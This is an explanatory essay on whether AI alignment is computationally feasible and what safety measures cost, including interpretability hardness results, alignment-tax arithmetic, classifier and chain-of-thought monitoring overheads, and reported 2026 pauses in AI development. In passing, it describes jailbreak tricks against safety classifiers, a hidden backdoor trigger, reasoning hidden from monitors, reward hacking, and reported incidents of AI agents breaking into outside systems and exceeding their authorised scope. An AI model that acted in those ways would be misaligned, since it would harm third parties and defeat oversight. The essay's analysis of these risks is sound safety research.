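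An explanation of a network doesn't help if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stronger version of its principle, called "train and explain". It says that for every training algorithm there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If that constant were 1, explaining Grok 4 would cost about $490 million, the same as training it. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100% and a small price for avoiding catastrophe. A constant of 100 would also satisfy the conjecture, but the explanation would then cost about $49 billion.

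The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and update its explanation after each adjustment to the weights. Anyone who watches two large primes being multiplied knows the factors of the result, but they may be impossible to find from the result alone. A network's structure could be just as hard to recover after training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center argues that if a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

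Hardness results also apply to ordinary interpretability. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the search for circuits, the parts of a network that account for some behaviour, are NP-hard or harder. Some remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do. These theorems concern the worst case and a search that starts from a finished network, so they don't rule out an efficient algorithm that tracks the network during training, especially if it doesn't need to find the smallest possible circuit. But they make it risky to assume that developers can train a network first and work out its structure later.

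In ARC's main version of the principle, the estimator doesn't check the explanation for false claims. ARC thinks that guarding against them might multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights. For a network with a hundred billion weights, an estimate that should take as long as 10,000 runs would then take as long as 10¹⁵ runs. ARC considers this unlikely to be feasible, and argues that an explanation doesn't need a separate check if it comes from a program that observed all of training. Developers would still have to make sure the program was correct and nothing had tampered with it.

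Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained. An ARC researcher later wrote that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem where the estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". One idea is to treat the explanation as a compressed description of the weights. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, and a short description of the weights would not reveal what the network does with the result.

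Another difficulty is that no formula describes the real requests customers make of an agent. ARC would let the estimator learn about these requests from samples, on the grounds that nobody has optimised them to look safe, whereas training has optimised the network to look good to its developers. This distinction is sensible for ordinary customers, but less convincing when an attacker writes requests designed to look harmless or when an agent's own earlier actions determine what it sees next.

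## Do complexity lower bounds show that alignment is infeasible?

The hardness results so far concern particular schemes, such as debate with a black-box judge. Some theorists have tried to prove that alignment requires too many resources under any scheme, including those not yet invented. Many of these attempts rely on a lower bound, a minimum amount of some resource that every method must use. If that minimum were large enough, looking for better approximations would be pointless.

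### Agreement without shared starting beliefs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, including people and AI systems, and M objectives. For each objective, the world can be in any of D states, and every state has a score from 0 to 1. The agents don't know the real state, but each has some information about it and a prior, the probabilities it started with. They send one another their estimates of the score and update their beliefs. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every two agents' estimates for every objective end up within ε of each other.

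Suppose a person and an AI assistant are planning a trip, and 100 yes-or-no features describe how it might turn out, such as whether the flight leaves at night and whether the hotel is quiet. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible trips, so D is about 10³⁰. If the person expects a score of 0.4 and the assistant expects 0.8, they haven't agreed yet.

Assistance games assume that both players start with the same prior, so they can disagree only because they have seen different things. Nayebi drops this assumption and proves that perfect reasoners can still agree. The number of messages they need is at most a constant multiple of:

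M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

The first term is the amount of communication needed to find a common prior. While the agents disagree, at least one of every N or so messages lets some agent distinguish states it couldn't tell apart before. No agent can distinguish more than D states, so after roughly N × D of these informative messages there must be a single prior that fits everyone's beliefs. The agents then adopt that prior and keep exchanging estimates, and the second term is the communication this takes. The estimates now move up and down at random in steps of about ε but have to stay between 0 and 1, so a large disagreement can't last long.

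For the trip, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the first term is about 5 × 10³⁰ and the second is 1.3 million. At a billion messages a second, finding the common prior could take more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. Agents who already share a prior need only the second stage, whose bound Nayebi takes from a theorem Scott Aaronson proved in 2005. That bound doesn't depend on D, so it would be the same for a trip with a thousand features.

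But these upper bounds show only that a certain number of messages is enough, and a better method might need far fewer. Nayebi's lower bound for all possible methods is a constant multiple of M N² log(1/ε) bits, and it doesn't contain D either. For the trip it comes to about 13 bits.

D appears in a lower bound only for a narrower class of methods. In these methods, no single bit may change the likelihood of a message by more than a constant factor, and the agents must first find a common prior by satisfying a particular set of equations. The agents' starting information must also have a special structure. The bound is then a constant multiple of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν is the distance between the agents' priors.

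| Result | Applies to | Size for the trip, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | Every method | 13 bits |
| Restricted lower bound, ν = 0.1 | Methods that find a common prior in one particular way | 5 × 10²⁹ bits |
| Upper bound, different priors | Nayebi's method | 5 × 10³⁰ messages |
| Upper bound, shared prior | Aaronson's method | 1.3 million messages |

### Perfect agents with the hardest possible problem

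Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard even for perfect reasoners who communicate clearly, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems. This is true if the real agents face the same problem as the ideal ones. But the lower bounds are worst-case results, which show only that alignment is this hard for some objectives and priors. It may be easier for the objectives and priors that real agents have.

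For example, the person and the assistant might both treat the 100 features of the trip as independent. Each could then describe their whole prior with 100 probabilities, and they could compare priors in 200 messages instead of 5 × 10³⁰. Real features aren't fully independent, but people rarely have a separate opinion about each of 10³⁰ trips.

The definition of agreement also rules out the shortcut of having the assistant copy the person's estimate, because each agent's estimate has to follow from its own prior and what it has learned. But when the question is how much someone would enjoy a trip, that person may want the assistant to copy their estimate.

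Nayebi mainly concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, because the lower bound grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives. Unsurprisingly, people who wanted agreement on 10³⁰ unrelated objectives would need an enormous number of messages, but this doesn't show that human values are unrelated. For example, someone who mentions getting seasick has told the assistant something about their preferences about ferries, cruises and whale-watching tours. Nayebi sensibly recommends agreeing on a small set of values, delegating some decisions, and revealing other preferences as they become relevant, and calls for "cautious optimism".

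### Does limited computation make reward hacking inevitable?

Agents with limited computing power can't update their beliefs exactly, so Nayebi lets them estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. The upper bound on their running time is exponential in D. For the trip, this bound is a number with more than 10³¹ digits.

A shared prior removes D from this bound but doesn't make it small. In Nayebi's example, two agents need to be within 0.5 of each other only about half the time, though their conversation must also be hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. The bound then has about 19 trillion digits, and Nayebi points out that it far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But its size is due more to the method and the proof than to the difficulty of agreement. Scores run only from 0 to 1, so many pairs of agents would be within 0.5 of each other before communicating.

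Another lower bound applies to agents that prepare by drawing samples from one another's priors. If two priors differ only about an event with probability ν, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice the difference. Nayebi makes this exponential in D by choosing an event with a probability of about e^(−D). For the trip, that probability would have more than 10²⁹ zeros after the decimal point, whereas a trip picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the lower bound is only about a billion samples, which a large developer could collect.

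Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable". The theorem supports the weaker claim that random sampling will miss some very rare states, possibly including ones where the reward is wrong. For reward hacking to occur, a system would still have to find and exploit those states.

The practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Nayebi recommends that developers concentrate on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, instead of trying to cover all situations equally, and set a separate error limit for each group of situations. Suppose an agent has permission to delete files in one task out of 10,000. By testing only those tasks, developers get as many relevant tests from 3,000 runs as from 30 million random ones. But they have to know which situations are dangerous, and the theorem doesn't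 identify them.

### What follows from demanding perfect safety?

A more sweeping argument for impossibility is that the more capable an AI system is, the more harm its mistakes can do, so the fewer mistakes people should accept. In the limit, they should accept none. But nobody can find or recognise a perfectly safe system, so nobody can make highly capable AI safe.

The claim about recognition is correct in the worst case. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, we can build an agent that acts safely when the formula is true and dangerously when it is false. The agent is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of the variables' values. Checking this is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that an NP puzzle has no solution. This result closely resembles the hardness result for verifying ReLU networks.

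The same proof works if people tolerate a failure rate, but only one below 2⁻ᵐ, because an unsafe agent of this kind might fail on only one input. This threshold shrinks as the input grows. With 30 bits it is about one in a billion, and a computer can check all billion or so inputs. With 100 bits it is about 10⁻³⁰, so the proof doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion, even though that is a strict standard. By the rule of three, about three billion random tests without a failure would then be good evidence that the agent meets that tolerance, subject to the usual limits of testing.

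The argument that nobody can find a safe system is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, which has billions of dimensions, so training would miss them. They supposedly have zero volume because a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But if safety varies continuously with the weights and a network is safe by some margin, then all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, and together they have positive volume. Only a safe network exactly on the boundary could then become unsafe through an arbitrarily small change.

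The safe set has zero volume if safety means producing one exact number with no tolerance. That standard is too strict, because every plank ever cut to one metre would also fail it.

A related argument, that safe behaviours are too rare to find, doesn't show that alignment is infeasible, because an agent usually has many safe ways to behave and training doesn't choose at random. The argument counts the ways to answer yes or no to every m-bit question, of which there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ. If only one of them is safe, then with ten bits a random choice is safe about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries. Similar arithmetic would show that nobody can train a network to read handwriting. Only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings of 10,000 digit images is entirely correct, yet ordinary networks get more than 99% of the labels right.

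A less mathematical version of the argument is that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but would need examples of every safety rule to teach a system all of them. This would be a paradox if a network could learn only the rules its examples were chosen to illustrate. But language models learned to write grammatically from ordinary text, even though nobody can list all the rules of English grammar. The argument depends on safety not generalising as well as grammar, which is an open question.

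Without the demand for perfection, what remains is the real difficulty of ruling out rare failures when tests don't resemble use.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out a safety checker?

Undecidability arguments are meant to show something even stronger, that no amount of computing power would be enough. They rely on a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

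*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. It assumes that a judge program can tell whether any output is acceptable, and asks whether a checker could decide if an AI system will always satisfy the judge. If there were a perfect checker, someone could write an AI system that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the checker approves it, and behaves well if the checker doesn't, so the checker would be wrong either way.

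Undecidability rules out a checker that correctly determines whether every possible program is safe. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The halting problem is also undecidable, yet a program that only prints "hello" clearly halts. Developers can also avoid building systems they can't check.

Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A standard network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so with L-bit inputs a computer could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ of them and run the judge on each output. Safety is then decidable, but checking every 100-bit input would take about 10³⁰ runs. They prefer to run the judge whenever the network produces an output, and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge's check, without any analysis of the network. The method requires extra computation and makes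 some answers less useful, and someone still has to write the judge.

Undecidability can return when an agent calls a network repeatedly in a loop that might never end. A judge that waits for a final output may never get one. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, which makes the question decidable again. But the agent could delete someone's files long before reaching the limit, so the judge would also have to check each action.

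Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He concedes that an algorithm can decide whether a fixed, finite system is safe, though this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. But no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for every possible finite system, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A company releasing one product doesn't need to know whether a property holds for every system, but Gumbau Mezquita thinks the question matters for an agent that rewrites itself, because nobody knows in advance which finite system it will become.

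The paper therefore applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether its next change to itself will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That inference goes too far. Suppose an agent rewrites itself every night to switch between two programs, and its developers have proved that both are safe. Its behaviour keeps changing, but one short proof covers its whole future. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that this agent isn't truly general, because the paper's definition of generality includes unrestricted self-modification. In that case, the result is that nobody can certify an agent that is free to turn into any program. That is a good reason to restrict how agents modify themselves, but it doesn't show that every useful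 agent needs such freedom.

Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues against debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling on the grounds that any supervisor that could check a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. But the judge in a debate only has to assess one small claim, not predict everything that an arbitrary program might do.

More generally, the paper shows that a checker can't always be right, always reach a verdict and always be fast. Engineers usually give up always reaching a verdict. A compiler, for example, rejects some programs that would have worked, because it can't confirm that they follow the rules. A safety checker could likewise reject every agent it can't prove safe. But it might then reject every agent worth using, and neither Rice's theorem nor Trakhtenbrot's establishes how likely that is.

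### Who chooses the hard cases?

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be tractable in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that, even for a network of three simple units, deciding whether any weights fit all the training examples is NP-complete. Yet developers now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. They can do this because they don't need a perfect fit, they use networks far larger than the smallest that would work, and real data have patterns that the hardest cases lack.

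Some of the problems behind alignment schemes are also hard in the worst case, but particular instances have proved tractable. AssistanceZero learned to help people build houses, and researchers verified the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

However, developers could tell that training worked by measuring the error on new data, whereas an approximate safety check may fail without anyone noticing. Also, a problem being easy in typical cases is not very reassuring if someone is looking for the hard ones. For example, it is usually easy to find a factor of a whole number, because almost three quarters of them are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. But people who want a number that is hard to factor multiply two large primes, and much of the world's encryption has relied on such numbers.

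An optimiser can also find failures that are extremely rare in random tests. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, opens to one random guess in ten billion. But if each dial clicks at the right number, a burglar needs at most 100 tries. Reinforcement learning can find a flaw in a reward in much the same way, if every step towards exploiting the flaw earns slightly more reward. The number of random tests that an agent has passed is therefore a poor guide to how long an optimiser would take to make it fail.

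The difficulty of finding failures limits attackers too. If an agent fails on a single 100-bit input and nothing hints at which one, an attacker who knows no more than the testers has no better chance of finding it. If there are hints, testers can use them too, by running an optimiser to search for failures before release.

This balance disappears when one side has information that the other lacks. Someone who tampered with the training might know a secret phrase that triggers the failure. An agent could even have a trigger that nobody knows how to produce. For example, it might behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, which it could check with a single multiplication. Testers who could only run the agent would never see it misbehave, though someone who could read its weights might notice that it was checking for the factors.

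## How much extra cost can an alignment scheme carry and still be used?

A company may decide not to use an alignment scheme it could run, because a rival without one sells an equally capable system for half the price. In 2016 Christiano described how this could happen with what he called prosaic AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and it would be prosaic if developers built it without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment means aligning such a system.

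Christiano thought that if nobody knew how to do this, developers might agree to keep their systems weak enough to control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and even a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues asked for a solution that was scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working when agents become more capable than people. An economical one costs no more and performs no worse than other ways of training agents, so nobody has a reason to build unaligned agents. A pragmatic one lets people say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones, even if they aren't perfectly trustworthy.

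Taken literally, "economical" means an alignment tax of zero. Hubinger sets a looser standard in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A scheme is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want AGI to do. Hubinger rejects "do nothing" as a proposal because it makes the world no safer, even though it can't directly cause a catastrophe.

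A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Reinforcement learning in a realistic environment might produce a very useful agent, but collecting the experience could be too expensive. Iterated amplification might be cheap to train but produce a system that can't solve problems that need a flash of insight, if people can't split such problems into parts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later renamed the training test "implementation competitiveness" and defined it by how hard a plan is to carry out. On that definition, a scheme could also fail because it needs scarce expertise.

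### Calculating the tax

The alignment tax can be written as a ratio:

tax = (cost of the aligned system − cost of the best unaligned system) / cost of the best unaligned system

Both systems must be equally capable. If the aligned one makes more mistakes, its cost should include whatever is needed to close the gap, such as a larger model. If nothing closes the gap, the ratio has no finite value, and the scheme fails on performance no matter how little it costs to train.

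Suppose an unaligned assistant costs $100 million to train and $300 million to run over its lifetime. One scheme adds 2% to the training cost and 24% to the running cost, because a second program checks every answer. Another adds 50% to the training cost and only 1% to the running cost.

| | Unaligned | Checks every answer | Trains for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $100 million | $102 million | $150 million |
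| Running | $300 million | $372 million | $303 million |
| Total | $400 million | $474 million | $453 million |
| Tax | – | 18.5% | 13.3% |

If ten times as many people used the assistant, the tax would rise to 23% for the scheme that checks every answer and fall to 2.6% for the one that trains for longer. An expensive training method may therefore add little to the lifetime cost of a popular product. The Alignment Research Center's target is to explain a network for about the cost of training it. Meeting that target would roughly double this assistant's training cost but add only 25% to its lifetime cost.

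A tax can also change as systems grow. Suppose a scheme adds $100,000 to a system that costs $1 million, and the extra cost grows with the square root of the system's cost. For a system that costs $100 million, the scheme would add $1 million, so the tax would fall from 10% to 1%. If the extra cost grew with the square of the system's cost, the tax would rise from 10% to 1,000%. We can't tell from a measurement on a small model how the extra cost will grow.

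In practice, researchers usually measure the loss of performance and leave it as a difference in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax this way:

tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training)

Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, so a model that falls from 80 to 77 has a tax of three points. Developers can't easily limit the tax during training, because calculating the score takes a lot of compute and gradient descent often can't use it directly. The paper therefore limits a smooth substitute, the model's error on reference data, and only to a first approximation.

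To measure how much usefulness a model loses through alignment, it has to be compared with the same model before alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful safety training makes a model's answers to harmless questions in different languages. Suppose a model gives good answers to 92% of questions in English and 75% in Swahili before safety training, and to 90% and 70% afterward. Safety training then accounts for a loss of two points in English and five in Swahili. Of the 20-point gap between the two languages after training, 17 points were already there.

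*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, points out that studies of the alignment tax measure several different things under particular training and testing conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Safety training and its budgets

The best-known compute figures for safety training come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT. It measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it further on examples written by people took 4.9, and training it with RLHF took 60. RLHF therefore added about 1.6% to the training compute.

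RLHF also made the model worse at several standard language tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning reversed most of this decline. It reduced the losses on every test, and the model beat GPT-3 on one of them, but it still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty for differing from the earlier model worked less well, because it made the model worse at doing what people asked and never fully restored the lost scores.

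The alignment tax was probably negative for OpenAI's customers. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" found that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in its size, so a company would choose training like this even if it had no interest in safety. But this was mainly training to follow instructions, and the paper reports that the models usually obeyed users even when obeying could cause harm. The results are much weaker evidence about the cost of training a model to refuse something a customer wants.

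The budget for human time was also small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, usually had only one judge each comparison. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Having three people judge every comparison would have revealed more of the disagreements but tripled the labour cost.

More recent methods replace much of this labour with text written by models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model behaves better if its original training text includes stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that behave well. The models had 6.9 billion weights, and about 1% of their training text was such documents, written by other language models. The test questions offered a safe action and a tempting unsafe one. On questions matching the documents, the models chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 45%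 for models trained without the documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, and the extra text accounts for about 200 of them. Writing the text may take slightly more compute than training on it. If a model with 32 billion weights wrote all 5.5 billion tokens, at two operations per weight, this would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.5% of the compute for the training run. Some of the models that wrote the documents also reason before they write, which would raise the figure. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so developers could save most of this compute.

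The larger drawback may be the loss of capability, which was up to four percentage points on average across seven standard tests. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but it might matter to a developer trying to sell the best model on the market. The safety result is also narrow. It comes from a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the model was tested on choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

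### Checking answers as the system runs

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models and stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are trained on examples that language models generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

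According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's earlier classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. But attackers could still hide a request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50%.

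Anthropic then found a much cheaper arrangement. A tiny program called a probe reads the numbers that the model has already calculated while producing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. It screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. If the probe costs a share c₁ of the model's running compute, the classifier costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of conversations, the total is:

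overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

For example, if the probe adds 0.1% to compute, the classifier adds 35%, and the probe sends one conversation in fifty to the classifier, the average overhead is 0.8%. Anthropic reports an actual overhead of about 1%, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes as a fortyfold reduction compared with running the new classifier on every conversation. The refusal rate on harmless requests also fell, to 0.05%, because a false alarm from the probe now leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

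This is probably the best evidence that an alignment tax can fall quickly once engineers work on it. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on every kind of forbidden question. The saving depends on dangerous conversations being rare and on the probe detecting them, since the better classifier checks only what the probe flags. The system also covers only a short list of forbidden topics, whereas a check on whether an agent is deleting the wrong files would have to examine a much larger share of the agent's ordinary work.

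Checks that require more reasoning use more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a written safety policy and reasons about whether an answer breaks it. In some launches, this reasoning took as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute, which adds 19% (16/84) to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI often starts with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. It also saves compute by using small classifiers to choose what to check, and reduces waiting time by sometimes running the check after the user has received the answer. Intervening after the fact is adequate for a rude remark but less so for an irreversible action.

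The reasoning model also saves human time but uses more compute. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled, and its developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes. With the reasoning model, they can just edit the policy. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

Another check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this caught misbehaviour much more effectively than looking at actions and answers alone in nearly all the cases it examined. Larger models can do more of their reasoning in a single forward pass, where a monitor can't read it. A developer can instead use a smaller model and let it write for longer, which gives similar capability and more readable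 reasoning but takes more compute to run. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

OpenAI gives no single figure for this tax, but it can be estimated from model size and the number of tokens written. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 20 billion weights needs 8,000. At two operations per weight per token, the larger model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the smaller one 3.2 × 10¹⁴, a tax of 60%. The smaller model would also take longer to answer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. However, the smaller model usually takes less compute to train, so the tax over its lifetime could be lower.

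OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once and tested capability on mathematics, science and programming, so the trade-off might differ in other training runs or subjects. OpenAI can also avoid some of the overhead by questioning a model about its answer only when something looks suspicious. The models' reasoning about these follow-up questions revealed more than their replies did.

### How much of a lead does a scheme use up?

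Hubinger's training test depends on how far ahead a developer is. An extra training cost can be converted into time if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. A developer who pays the tax reaches a given level of capability later than one who doesn't, by this many years:

delay = log(1 + tax) / log 5

A tax of 1.6%, the figure for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, delays a developer by about four days. A tax of 100% delays it by about five months, and a scheme that makes training ten times as expensive delays it by 17 months. A developer with a six-month lead could therefore double its training costs and stay ahead, but it would fall behind if it multiplied them by ten. These estimates assume that capability depends only on compute and that rivals bear no tax. If every developer bore the same tax, none would fall behind the others.

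Training compute grows by about 6% in two weeks, so a two-week pause in all training would set a developer back about as much as a 6% tax.

### Will developers skip an expensive scheme?

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 supports the view that they will. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it develops dangerous systems, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that a new version in February dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

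Here Anthropic, which had presented itself as unusually cautious, applied almost exactly Hubinger's test for training competitiveness. This is good evidence that competition limits how much time a developer will give up. It is weaker evidence about smaller overheads, because Anthropic had also accepted a 23.7% overhead for its original classifiers while rivals were free to do without them.

Christiano's worry about defectors also depends on how fast their advantage compounds. Suppose developers who skip a scheme start with 5% of the market and grow by 30% a year, while the others grow by 20%. They would need about 37 years to catch up, which gives governments plenty of time to react. If they instead grew tenfold a year and the others fivefold, they would catch up in just over four years. A tax that is harmless in a slow-growing industry may therefore be decisive when growth is fast.

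Skipping an alignment scheme isn't always profitable. Customers have to be able to use the best unaligned alternative, and they may not be able to use an agent that ignores its instructions. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. When misbehaviour is this visible, the product needs some alignment to work. The alignment tax matters most for failures that are rare, hidden or harmful mainly to people other than the customer.

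### Can developers agree to pay more?

Some researchers think that requiring alignment schemes to add little overhead and build on current methods could rule out every safe one. Many at MIRI doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI and wanted to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Hubinger's overview covers only proposals for building advanced AI with machine learning, so it leaves out work on safer foundations for AI and global agreements not to build advanced AI. That limit is reasonable for a survey, but a reader who treats the survey as a list of all the options may conclude that a safe scheme with little overhead must exist.

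Christiano replied that nobody had a convincing argument that prosaic alignment was infeasible, and that such claims are hard to establish because they cover every possible method. If someone found strong evidence that it was infeasible, he thought the finding would be extremely important, since people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers could learn whether it was feasible only by trying to align the systems that developers were likely to build.

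The two sides also have different standards of success. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* says that MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. Under Christiano's standard, a scheme has to remain practical only until more capable systems can take over improving it. Under MIRI's, every developer would have to keep using some safe method indefinitely, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless the overhead were close to zero or the requirement were strictly enforced.

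Developers will sometimes give up time without an agreement, as OpenAI did in 2026. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after further incidents. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

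These pauses followed incidents that everyone could see, so they don't show that a company would give up as much to prevent a failure nobody had yet observed. OpenAI also had an unusually direct reason to stop, because its own systems were causing the trouble.

An agreement could go further by imposing the same burden on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Coordinating on pace requires more companies to agree, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

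Evaluators cost little compared with training a frontier model, so one company can use them without falling far behind competitors that don't. A scheme that made training ten times as expensive would require every serious competitor either to adopt it too or to accept a delay of about 17 months. Any agreement to do so would also need a way to detect companies that secretly trained without the scheme, since they would gain 17 months.
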